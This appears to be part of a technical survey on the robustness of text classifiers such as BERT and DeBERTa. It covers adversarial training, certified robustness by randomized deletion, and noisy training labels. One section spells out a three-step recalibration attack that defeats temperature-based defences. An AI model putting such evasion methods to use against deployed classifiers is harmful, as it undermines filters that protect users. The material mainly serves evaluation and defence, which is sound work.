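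| The same, adjusted by entropy | 91.76 | 43.27 | 53.27 | 1.1 |

The three vector-space methods raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by only 2 to 4 points. The gains were no larger with other models, and sometimes accuracy fell. On a second set of film reviews, for example, PGD lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.94% to 5.35%. The three methods also raised BERT's clean accuracy slightly, by up to 1.1 points on SST-2. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target such as 95% for the correct class instead of 100%, improved robustness more, with almost no drawback.

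Vector-space training probably helps so little because its shifts don't resemble real changes to a text. A small shift moves the vector for "hate" to a point that matches no word, while replacing the word moves it to another word's vector, which is often much further away. Two methods, ASCC and DNE, address this by keeping the shifts within the region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms. However, they need a list of synonyms in advance, and an attacker can use words that are not on it.

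Another mismatch is that a typo can change the number of vectors representing a text, which shifting the original vectors cannot do. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) shows that swapping two neighbouring letters in "reactivate" turns one token into three, "react", "via" and "te", which adds two vectors.

### Why a high training temperature looks so effective

The two temperature-based methods stand out in the benchmark. They raised accuracy under TextFooler from under 7% to over 40%, even though they do not search for harmful changes and add only about 10% to training time.

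Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the raw scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Wang and Lin trained with a temperature of 10. Their own variant, which scored 43.27%, adds half of the prediction's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, to this temperature. With two classes the entropy is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the temperature varies only between 10 and 10.35. The variant beat the fixed temperature on all four of their classification tasks, but it is unclear why such a small change would matter. The large gain clearly comes from the high temperature itself.

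For example, the classifier's raw scores for the review "I hate this so much!" differed by 7.5, which gave a probability of 0.9995 for "negative". During training at a temperature of 10, the scores have to differ by 75 to give the same probability. If the developer then removes the temperature, as Raina and colleagues do, the probability of "positive" is about $e^{-75}$, or $3 \times 10^{-33}$, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of "negative" to exactly 1.

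TextFooler ranks words by how far deleting each one lowers the probability the classifier gives its predicted label. Suppose that deleting "hate" reduces the difference between the two labels' scores from 75 to 40, while deleting "so" barely changes it. Both deletions leave the probability at 1, so both words receive a score of zero and TextFooler cannot rank one above the other. It has the same problem when it compares substitutes. Accuracy under attack therefore rises even if the right words would fool the classifier just as easily.

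### The illusion of robustness

Raina and colleagues call this effect the illusion of robustness and demonstrate it without training a model. They took a finished DeBERTa classifier for film-review sentences and multiplied its raw scores by a large number. This can't change the classifier's answer for any text, because the highest score remains the highest. Yet its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug.

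To check that the inflated scores had disrupted the attack, they also compared how TextFooler ranked the words in each text with and without those scores. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

An attacker who knows about the effect can undo it in three steps:

1. Collect the classifier's raw scores on some ordinary labelled texts, and find the temperature at which its probabilities best match those labels.
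2. Divide the raw scores by that temperature and run the attack on the resulting probabilities, which now respond to small changes again.
3. Send the altered texts that succeed to the original classifier, which will make the same mistakes because rescaling doesn't change its answers.

The table shows how this recalibration affected several versions of DeBERTa that had looked robust. The figures are percent accuracy under TextFooler, averaged over three training runs.

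| Version of the classifier | Ordinary attack | Recalibrated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary training, scores multiplied afterwards | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary training with normalized gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| PGD with normalized gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| Training temperature of 200, normalized gradients | 56.6 | 26.8 |

Normalizing the gradient, which means rescaling it to the same length at every training step, raised the classifier's average confidence from 97.1% to 99.96%. A researcher who used this routine-looking detail in PGD training and then tested the classifier with an ordinary attack would conclude that adversarial training had tripled its robustness, when it had not measurably improved it. PGD without normalized gradients gained only 2 points, but that gain remained after recalibration.

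Very low confidence can also make an attack less effective. When the researchers shrank the scores until every probability was close to 50%, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Fitting a temperature to labelled texts did not undo this. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best brought accuracy back down to 22.0%, but that search takes many more queries and is easier for a service to notice.

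### Would the 43% survive a recalibrated attack?

Most of the gain Wang and Lin report is probably not real robustness, though a small part likely is. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger at default settings and report no recalibrated attack. They cite Raina and colleagues and credit the temperature methods with counteracting the illusion of robustness, but results from a default attack can't distinguish real robustness from the illusion.

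The closest available test is in the last row of the table above. Training at a temperature of 200 appeared to gain 38 points over the 18.8% that the same training without it scored after recalibration. Only 8 of those points remained once the attacker recalibrated. They may come from the wider gap between scores, since an attacker has to change the text more to reverse it. The gain varied a good deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

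Both papers tested BERT with a training temperature of 10 on the same film-review set, which allows a closer comparison. Wang and Lin found that the temperature raised accuracy under an ordinary TextFooler attack from 3.9% to 35.3%, a gain of 31 points. Raina and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under a recalibrated attack from 21.0% to 25.9%, a gain of 5 points. Only the gains are comparable, because the starting points differ widely even though both papers used default settings from the same software. If a gain of 5 to 8 points also holds for SST-2, BERT's 43% would fall to between 10% and 15%. This is an extrapolation, since Raina and colleagues tested neither SST-2 nor the variant with the entropy term.

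Even the small gain doesn't appear in every test. On news topics, raising the training temperature to 20 lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under the recalibrated attack from 29.5% to 23.5%. With about a tenth of the training data, the same temperature raised that accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. On tweets sorted by emotion, the higher temperature made no difference.

The apparent robustness may still help against an attacker who sees only rounded output such as "negative, 100%", because recalibration requires the raw scores or probabilities precise enough to recover them. Such an attacker could instead prepare texts on an ordinary classifier and send those, but Raina and colleagues found that this worked less well, leaving the high-temperature model with 46.9% accuracy under TextFooler. An attack that uses only the labels would not depend on the probabilities, and neither paper tested one. A figure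 like 43% may therefore apply to an attacker who relies on rounded probabilities, but the developer should not expect it to hold against anyone with access to the model's scores.

### Adversarial training with little data

Cohen and colleagues recently applied adversarial training to BERT and DeBERTa classifiers trained on few examples, and tested them on random noise rather than on attacks found by search. In most experiments they used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small part of the network. LoRA, the best-known method, keeps each large table of weights fixed and trains only two much smaller tables, whose product is added to the large one.

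Their method takes one gradient step per batch. It shifts every number in the token vectors by 0.0001 in whichever direction raises the loss, and trains the network on the result. Performance depends heavily on the size of the shift. On Banking77, a set of customer questions sorted into 77 kinds of request, BERT trained on 1,000 examples reached 72.9% with shifts of 0.0001, 63.0% with shifts of 0.001 and 4.4% with shifts of 0.01.

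Adversarial training raised the accuracy of BERT with LoRA on clean text from 36.3% to 43.3% when only 5% of the Banking77 training set was used, but only from 91.6% to 91.8% with the full set. Since these gains are on clean text and are much larger with little data, adversarial training seems to help here mainly by reducing overfitting to a small training set.

The results on noisy text support the same conclusion. The table shows how many points of accuracy adversarial training added for DeBERTa on a small part of Banking77.

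| What the training adjusts | Clean text | A word replaced | A word deleted | Two words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA tables only | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| The whole network | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With LoRA, adversarial training improved accuracy more on clean text than on noisy text, so it made the classifier better overall but did not reduce the accuracy lost to noise. With full fine-tuning, the usual method for encoders, it added less than one point on noisy text. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a network with many trainable parameters may overfit the adversarial examples too. A simpler possibility is that LoRA without adversarial training had not learned the task well from so few examples, which left more room for improvement.

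For typos, they added real edits to the training. Their program picks one type of edit, such as deleting a letter, lists every version of the sentence with a single edit of that type, and chooses the version whose vectors lie furthest in the direction of the gradient. Because it has already computed the gradient, it doesn't have to run the whole network on each version. The next table gives DeBERTa's accuracy at classifying how two words are related, after training on 1,000 clean examples.

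| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Shifted vectors | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Shifted vectors and real edits | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Shifting the vectors did almost nothing against typos, as one would expect, since the shifts don't resemble the broken tokens that typos produce. Training on real edits recovered 15% to 19% of the accuracy lost to typos. That training included all three types of typo used in the test, so the figures don't measure how well the method handles unfamiliar types. The task also makes typos unusually hard to handle, because each input is two isolated words, with no context for guessing a misspelled one.

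### Detecting attacked texts instead

A developer can also leave the classifier vulnerable and try to detect attacked texts from what happens inside the classifier, as Tuck and Verma's detector does. Because a detector doesn't change the classifier, it can't directly lower accuracy on clean text, but every false alarm delays a legitimate text.

How much false alarms matter depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked texts and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones, and that 100 of every 10,000 incoming texts are attacks. It flags 90 attacks and 990 ordinary texts, so only one flagged text in twelve is an attack. Such a detector is more useful for selecting texts for a person to check than for blocking texts automatically.

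Detectors also need to be tested against attackers who know how they work, since that kind of test exposed the temperature methods. Such an attacker can discard any altered text that the detector would flag and keep searching, just as an attacker who knows about extreme confidence can recalibrate. High detection rates on standard attacks don't show how well a detector would work against this.

### How much of the weakness remains

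Combining defences helps a little. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on film reviews, combining a temperature of 200 with each of several kinds of adversarial training, and tested the classifiers with recalibrated attacks. The best combination against TextFooler used ASCC, the method based on synonyms. That classifier's accuracy was 86.4% on clean text, about 2 points lower than with ordinary training, and 27.4% under attack, so TextFooler still reversed about two thirds of its correct answers.

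These figures overstate the danger to the extent that TextFooler's edits changed the texts' correct labels. Excluding those texts, which are not valid attacks, could also change the ranking of the defences, because a defence may have made most of its gains on them.

Random noise limits the gains from training more firmly, because no training can recover information that the text has lost. The 7-billion-parameter model that gained 19 points still scored only 74% on film reviews with 30% character noise. At that level, more than 80% of five-letter words contain an error, and some of the remaining loss in accuracy may be impossible to recover.

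## What robustness can be proved?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, which a better attack can lower. A certificate gives a lower limit. It is a proof that no change within a stated size can alter the classifier's answer for a given text $x$:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le r,$$

where $d$ measures how much has changed and $r$ is the certified radius. The guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the changes, as *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying large language models against word substitutions, emphasizes.

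A classifier's answer can be certified and still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and whose certificates reach a given radius. Certificates are sound but not complete, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), so a text may lack a certificate because the proof is too weak, even if no successful attack exists. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest known attack.

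Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that replacing words with similar ones gives a median of $10^{31}$ versions of a film review. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to cover them all at once.

### Edit distance

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "I hate this so much!" is one edit away from "I really hate this so much!" and two from "I hate this". In most of the text certificates below, tokens are whole words, so a misspelled word counts as one replacement, however many of its letters are wrong. Many earlier certificates covered only replacements, so their guarantees no longer applied if an attacker inserted a single word.

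### Voting on texts with missing words

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, found a fairly simple way to certify edit distance. Their method, randomized deletion, works in three steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the text, deleting each token from each copy with probability $p$.
2. Classify every copy with an ordinary classifier, fine-tuned on texts with the same kind of gaps.
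3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.

This gives a guarantee because the copies of a text can be paired with copies of a version that has $r$ edits. In each pair, the same unedited words are deleted from both copies, and if an edit replaces a word, the old and new words are deleted together. Each edit then disappears from a pair with probability $p$, and all $r$ disappear with probability $p^r$. When all $r$ disappear, the two copies are identical and get the same vote. Only the other pairs can get different votes, so the edits can change any class's share of the vote by at most $1-p^r$. This is true however the classifier works, so it applies to BERT as well as to simpler models.

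Suppose the deletion rate is 0.9 and 85% of the copies of a review vote "negative" rather than "positive". Four edits can lower that share by at most $1-0.9^4$, or 34.4 points, to 50.6%, so "negative" still wins. Five edits could lower it by 41.0 points, to 44.0%, so the proof no longer works. The certified radius is four. In general, a class with vote share $\mu$ keeps its majority if $\mu-(1-p^r) \ge 1/2$, which gives

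$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

This matches the formula that Huang and colleagues derive for two classes with equal thresholds.

In that formula, $\mu$ is the share over all possible deletions, which the program can only estimate from a sample. Huang and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence bound. If the classifier labels 3,400 of 4,000 copies "negative", the observed share is 85%, but the 95% lower bound is about 84.0%. Certifying four edits requires 84.4%, so the radius falls to three. The certificate holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

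Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius $r$, because $p^r$ must be at least one half, where $p$ is the deletion rate. The maximum radius is 6 edits at a deletion rate of 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%, so a larger radius requires deleting more of the text.

### Radius, accuracy and cost

RS-Del was built for detecting malware, where the tokens are the bytes of a program file. On one set of Windows programs, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% and gave a median radius of 137 bytes, one short of the maximum at that rate. Certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91%. The median radius was only about 0.06% of a typical file, although it is large compared with the radii for text.

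Huang and colleagues changed how many votes a file needs to count as malware, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. The radius for harmless files shrinks, but this matters less because attackers have little reason to make harmless files look malicious. The same adjustment would suit a spam filter.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more than two classes and applied it to text. With several classes, edits may move votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so the lead must be at least twice $1-p^r$. The table gives the paper's results for RoBERTa with 90% of words deleted. LUN and SatNews are collections of reliable and unreliable news articles.

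| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median radius | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topics | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 | 2.4 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 3.3 |
| SpamAssassin, email | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 3.3 |
| LUN, news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 4.8 |
| SatNews, news | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 | 5.8 |

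On email and LUN, the median radius equals the maximum for this deletion rate, so the method limits the radius more than the classifier does. Deleting more words allows a larger radius on these datasets, but it soon leaves short texts with few or no words. An average AG News story still has about four words at 90% deletion. At 99%, most copies are empty and accuracy falls to 25%, which is chance level for four topics.

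These radii are small even compared with ordinary noise. An average IMDB review would contain about 11 errors at the rate Náplava and colleagues measured in native speakers' essays, but the certificate for a typical review covers only two. The classifier may well handle all 11 if they fall at random, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that.

Each text takes 3.3 seconds on a fast data-center graphics processor because the classifier runs 5,000 times, 1,000 to choose the answer and 4,000 to estimate the radius. At that rate, one such processor would need 38 days to process a million emails.

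Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this computation by weakening the guarantee. They run the full certificate only on a few hundred sample texts and use the results to set a confidence threshold. Their method then certifies a new text if the classifier's confidence on a single noisy copy exceeds the threshold, although choosing the text's label still takes 50 copies. The next table compares the certified accuracy of the two methods for RoBERTa on AG News, in percent, by the number of tokens an attacker may insert.

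| Certificate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, about 2,000 runs | 91.0 | 84.7 | 75.2 | 60.3 | 38.2 | 14.5 |
| Cheap approval | 92.0 | 66.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 10.3 | 4.5 |

The full certificate applies to each text separately, while the version that needs less compute only limits an average. Across future texts, on average, no more than a set share (5% by default) may be both approved and flipped by an attacker. At five insertions, this version approves only 4.5% of texts, so it would stay within the 5% limit even if every approval were wrong.

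### Adjusting the deletion rate to the text

A fixed deletion rate removes the same share of words from a 50-word review as from a 500-word one, although the longer one can lose a larger share. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the rate with length. On IMDB it keeps about 23 words of any review longer than average, so it deletes 95% of a 460-word review. A variant, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of words to keep in each range of lengths. The table gives clean accuracy and mean certified radius, with CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate. The Yelp task is to sort reviews by rating, from one to five stars.

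| Dataset | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ is also faster, at 1.8 to 2.5 seconds per text compared with 2.6 to 4.8 for CERT-ED, because it classifies shorter copies.

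The paper's headline result is that its median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more altered texts. Each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by several million, so the gain amounts to around five edits. Most of the gain comes from deleting more words overall rather than from adapting the deletion rate to text length. On email, the median certificate covers about $10^{39}$ texts with CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate and $10^{73}$ with AdaptDel+. Raising CERT-ED's rate to 95% gives $10^{67}$, with accuracy about a point higher than AdaptDel+'s. The pattern on LUN is similar. Adapting to length seems to add about one edit on these datasets.

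### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Voting also helps against attacks that make more changes than the certificate covers. In tests by Huang and colleagues, CERT-ED raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 22.1% to 56.1% on AG News, from 8.0% to 54.0% on IMDB, and from 36.2% to 95.5% on email.

Unlike the certified figures, these could fall under a better attack, and some already have. The researchers stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure, although every query to CERT-ED required classifying 100 copies. Under CLARE, which can insert words as well as replace them, CERT-ED kept 82.3% accuracy on IMDB. When Huang and colleagues later allowed two hours per text, it kept 67.5%. The later test used only 200 texts, but it also allowed fewer queries, so the longer time limit probably explains most of the drop.

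### Interval bounds and synonym sets

Two older approaches certify robustness only to synonym substitutions, but their guarantees hold even if the attacker replaces every word in the text. Both need a list of permitted substitutes for each word.

Jia and colleagues use interval bounds. For each number in a word's vector, they find the smallest and largest value among the permitted substitutes. They then calculate, layer by layer, the range each number in the network could take. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case within the final ranges, no combination of substitutes can change the answer. This takes little more computation than running the network normally. It involves no sampling, so the proof is certain.

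Interval calculations produce ranges that are too wide. Suppose a number lies between 0 and 1 and a later layer subtracts it from itself. The true result is 0, but the calculation treats the two values as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up with every layer. Jia and colleagues got useful bounds for convolutional and recurrent networks and a small attention model, partly by training the networks to keep the ranges narrow. Their best models were 75% accurate under attack on IMDB, compared with 8% after normal training. For BERT, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result, because the ranges grow exponentially with depth.

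*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) takes a vote of the classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text, so it works with any classifier. It replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from up to 100 related words. Two synonyms have mostly the same related words, so swapping one for the other barely changes the collection of copies. If the two sets of related words overlap by a share $q_i$ for the $i$-th word, replacing every word with a synonym can change a class's share of the vote by at most $1-\prod_i q_i$. With 20 replaceable words and 99% overlap for each, that is 18 percentage points.

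On IMDB, the method certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT and 81.16% with a convolutional network. Interval bounds certified 79.74% with the convolutional network, so most of the method's advantage came from being able to use BERT. More random replacement makes the vote more stable but less accurate. With up to 1,000 related words per position, the convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 67.5%.

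Ye and colleagues contrast their 87.35% with the 20.1% that an ordinary BERT scored under TextFooler. But the guarantee covers only substitutes on their list, which is limited to words with a similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler's default settings allow less similar words.

LipsLev, a newer method described in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), gives edit-distance certificates without voting. It rescales each layer to limit how much one edit can change the scores. The method works only for convolutional classifiers, and according to Huang and colleagues, its accuracy and guarantees are well below those of voting methods.

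### When the right answer should change

All edit-distance certificates assume that a small edit leaves the correct label unchanged. This is often false for sentiment. For example, one insertion turns "The film is good" into "The film is not good". If a classifier correctly labels the first sentence positive with a certified radius of one, it must also label the second positive. The certificate then guarantees an error, yet the first sentence still counts towards certified accuracy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word.

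The conflict is easy to quantify for randomized deletion. At a 90% deletion rate, one edit can move the vote by at most 10 points. A classifier that labels both film sentences correctly must therefore be unsure about both, giving the first no more than 60% positive votes and the second no less than 40%.

The conflict is milder in long reviews, which usually state their verdict more than once, so one "not" seldom reverses it. But in CERT-ED's own tests, the method lost more accuracy on IMDB than on any of the other four datasets. The loss is larger for star ratings, perhaps because a slight change in tone can separate four stars from five. On Yelp, CERT-ED lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 58.6%, and at least half of the reviews got no certificate against even one edit.

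Topic labels are less affected because a single word rarely determines them. A football report with an added "not" is still about sport, and it contains so many sport-related words that the few left after deletion are enough to identify the topic. The classifier was 91.7% accurate on AG News with about four words left per story, but only 85.6% accurate on IMDB with about 12 left per review. Huang and colleagues likewise expect fake-news detection to depend on features spread across the text, while sentiment classification sometimes depends on one adjective. For topics, a certificate can also rule out a known weakness, where swapping in a single word such as "Linux" flips a classifier's answer without changing the topic. CERT-ED's median certificate on AG News covers any three such swaps.

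Synonym certificates mostly avoid the conflict, since "hates" should not be on the list of synonyms for "likes", but their usefulness depends on the quality of that list.

Paraphrases cause the opposite problem, because they keep the meaning while changing most of the words. "I can't stand it" is four edits away from "I hate this so much!", while "I love this so much!" is only one. With any proof method, a radius large enough to include the paraphrase would also include the opposite opinion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic substitute for similarity of meaning. Paraphrases of long reviews are also impractical to certify. If a paraphrase of an average IMDB review took 100 edits, randomized deletion could certify that radius only by deleting at least 99.3% of the words, leaving fewer than two of the 231.

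## What happens when the training data itself is wrong or manipulated?

Certificates and adversarial training deal with changes to the text a classifier receives, but they don't help if it learned from bad examples. Annotators may have mislabeled some training texts, the texts may be full of typos, or someone may have planted examples that teach the classifier a hidden rule.

### Why random label errors often do little harm

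Suppose each news story in a training set is labelled with one of four topics, and 60% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, 40% of sports stories are labelled "sport" and 20% are labelled with each of the other three topics. Fine-tuning pushes the classifier's probabilities towards these shares, so "sport" still gets the highest probability and the classifier predicts the right topic. If every mislabelled sports story is instead labelled "business", that label covers 60% of sports stories, and the classifier learns to label sports stories "business".

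With $k$ classes and errors spread evenly across the other classes, the right label remains the most common as long as the share of wrong labels is below $(k-1)/k$, which is 75% for four classes and 50% for two. If all the errors go to one class, the limit is 50% regardless of the number of classes.

In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) gave a random wrong label to 70% of the training stories in AG News, which has four topics. That is close to the 75% at which the correct label would be no more common than each wrong one. BERT's accuracy on correctly labelled test stories fell by only about 10 points. With 108,000 training stories, BERT had enough data to distinguish the correct label, at 30%, from each wrong one, at about 23%.

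Label errors reduce accuracy more when the training set is smaller. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a ModernBERT-based classifier on 2,818 messages to answer questions such as which department should handle a support ticket. Its accuracy was 86.9% with the original labels. Random errors in 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.2, 3.4 and 8.7 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when 20% of the labels were changed to the option that the model already confused most with the right one. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a language model wrote both the messages and the labels.

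The 7.4 points are consistent with the right label's lead of 80% to 20%, because that lead applies only to clear cases. A borderline message might belong to option A with probability 55% and to B with 45%. If a fifth of A's labels become B, and a fifth of B's become some third option, the shares change to 44% for A and 47% for B, making B the most likely label. Evenly spread errors never change the order until they reach the limit.

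Random errors also affect calibration. With the original labels, the classifier's average confidence was almost 7 points above its accuracy, but with 40% of labels wrong, it was 24 points below. This would be expected if the classifier's probabilities follow the share of each label in the training data. However, Khan and Misri also calibrated the classifier on partly wrong labels, which may explain some of the shift.

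### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

If a developer knows which classes annotators confuse, the training can take this into account. The label-transition matrix $T$ contains the probability that a text of true class $i$ has the label $j$:

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\tilde{y}$ the one in the training data. The network still produces a probability $p_i$ for each true class, but during training the matrix converts these into probabilities for the labels that annotators would give. The loss becomes

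$$-\log \sum_i T_{i\tilde{y}}\, p_i .$$

This can work even when most labels are wrong. Suppose that 60% of sports stories are labelled "business" and 60% of business stories are labelled "technology". If the network assigns a sports story a probability of 100% for "sport", the matrix converts this to 40% "sport" and 60% "business", which matches how sports stories are labelled in the training data. If the network assigns 100% to "business" instead, the matrix produces 40% "business" and 60% "technology", which doesn't match those labels. The loss is therefore lowest for the true topic. After training, the developer removes the matrix and uses $p_i$ directly.

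A developer can easily estimate the matrix if enough texts in each class have both a noisy label and a verified one, by counting how often each class received each label. Without any verified texts, the noisy labels alone can't determine the matrix, since a group of stories labelled 40% "sport" and 60% "business" could be sports stories with many errors or business stories with fewer. Extra assumptions or records can help. *REALM* (2026), for example, assumes that each annotator is right with some fixed probability, which requires knowing who labelled what.

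The matrix also assumes that errors depend only on the true class, not on the particular text. Zhu and colleagues gave BERT the true matrix to rule out estimation errors, and tried several other methods for noisy labels. The best method improved accuracy by less than 4 points on artificial errors. A small gain makes sense when errors are spread evenly, because the right label is still the most likely one without any correction.

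### First the pattern, then the mistakes

Fine-tuned models tend to learn the regular pattern first and memorize individual errors later. Thousands of correctly labelled sports stories push the network in a similar direction, while random errors push it in different directions and largely cancel out. Once the network fits the correct labels well, most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong ones, and the network can reduce it only by memorizing those texts. When Zhu and colleagues trained BERT with random errors in 40% of the labels, its accuracy on correct test labels rose to a peak and then fell sharply.

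Early stopping means ending training near that peak. The developer sets aside some labelled texts for validation and keeps the version of the model that scores best on them. These labels can be noisy too. With evenly spread errors in a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, a classifier with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of about

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}.$$

With four classes and 40% of the labels wrong, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 55%. The measured accuracy is far too low, but it rises and falls with the true accuracy, so both peak at the same point.

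Sample selection drops suspicious examples during training, usually those with the highest loss. In one version, co-teaching, two networks each choose low-loss examples for the other to train on. When the label errors are artificial and training stops early, the loss separates wrong labels from right ones well. Zhu and colleagues measured an AUC above 0.9, which means a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one more than 90% of the time. But BERT already copes with such errors without selection, so selection could improve little.

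Using loss to pick out mislabeled examples has to happen early in training. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa for 20 passes through a version of AG News in which human annotators had mislabeled 37.8% of the examples. By then the models had memorized the errors, and loss separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUC of 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.46 for DeBERTa, where 0.5 is chance.

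Their own method uses gradients instead. It records which of the network's weights each example would change most, and flags the example if this pattern fits another class better than the labelled one. This raised the AUC to 0.77 and 0.72. However, it flagged only about 1% to 4% of the labels, so it is better for ranking texts to recheck than for estimating how many labels are wrong. Li and colleagues showed that removing flagged examples and retraining helps image classifiers, but did not test this on text.

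### When people make the mistakes

Human labeling errors are harder to deal with than random ones. According to *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), human errors are correlated with the text, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the task, and its losses on mislabeled examples overlap with its losses on correctly labeled ones.

The clearest comparison comes from *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024), a dataset of 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the online marketplace Allegro. Sellers had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, and experts had determined the right one. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, separately on the correct labels, the sellers' labels, and labels with 15% artificial errors. The table shows the percentage of correctly labelled test titles that each model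 classified correctly.

| Training labels | Ordinary training | Best of nine methods for noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| 15% errors, spread evenly | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| 15% errors, between categories the model confuses | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| 15% errors, made by sellers | 63.7 | 63.7 |

At the same error rate, the sellers' mistakes lowered the score by 11 points, while evenly spread mistakes lowered it by 3. None of the nine methods recovered any of the 11 points, and one that drops high-loss examples lowered the score by another 4.6.

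Although the average is 15%, most labels are wrong in some categories. Sellers often list safety shoes under ankle boots, and all-season tires under summer tires. In such categories the classifier learns the wrong label, as it did with "business" instead of "sport" in the example above. A transition matrix could in principle correct this, but for 5,692 categories it would have 32 million entries, about 64 for every title in the dataset.

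Early stopping is also less useful here. The model reproduced up to 70% of the sellers' wrong labels on titles it had not trained on, so it had evidently learned the sellers' patterns of error, not just memorized individual listings. A validation set with sellers' labels would count these errors as correct.

Labels produced by simple rules cause similar problems. Zhu and colleagues tested classifiers on news headlines in Hausa, a West African language. The training labels came from word lists, such as a list of African countries for the topic "Africa". About half the labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35 points lower than with correct labels, a much larger drop than BERT's when 70% of AG News labels were randomly wrong. No method for handling noisy labels raised accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

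Error rates this high are not unusual in cheap labels. *NoiseBench* (2024), a benchmark for recognizing names in news articles, reports an error rate of 5.5% for expert labels and 36.6% for labels chosen by a majority vote of crowd workers. Always picking the best of the workers' answers would still leave an error rate of 15.3%. Since the methods above recover so little, rechecking labels in the most easily confused classes is probably more worthwhile than more elaborate training.

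### Typos in the training texts

Errors in the training texts do much less damage than errors in their labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the two kinds of error in three small or older generative models, fine-tuned on 10,000 Yelp reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table shows accuracy on clean test reviews, and the percentages in its headings are the share of training reviews affected.

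| Model | Clean training data | 20% labels flipped | 30% labels flipped | 40% labels flipped | 40% with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

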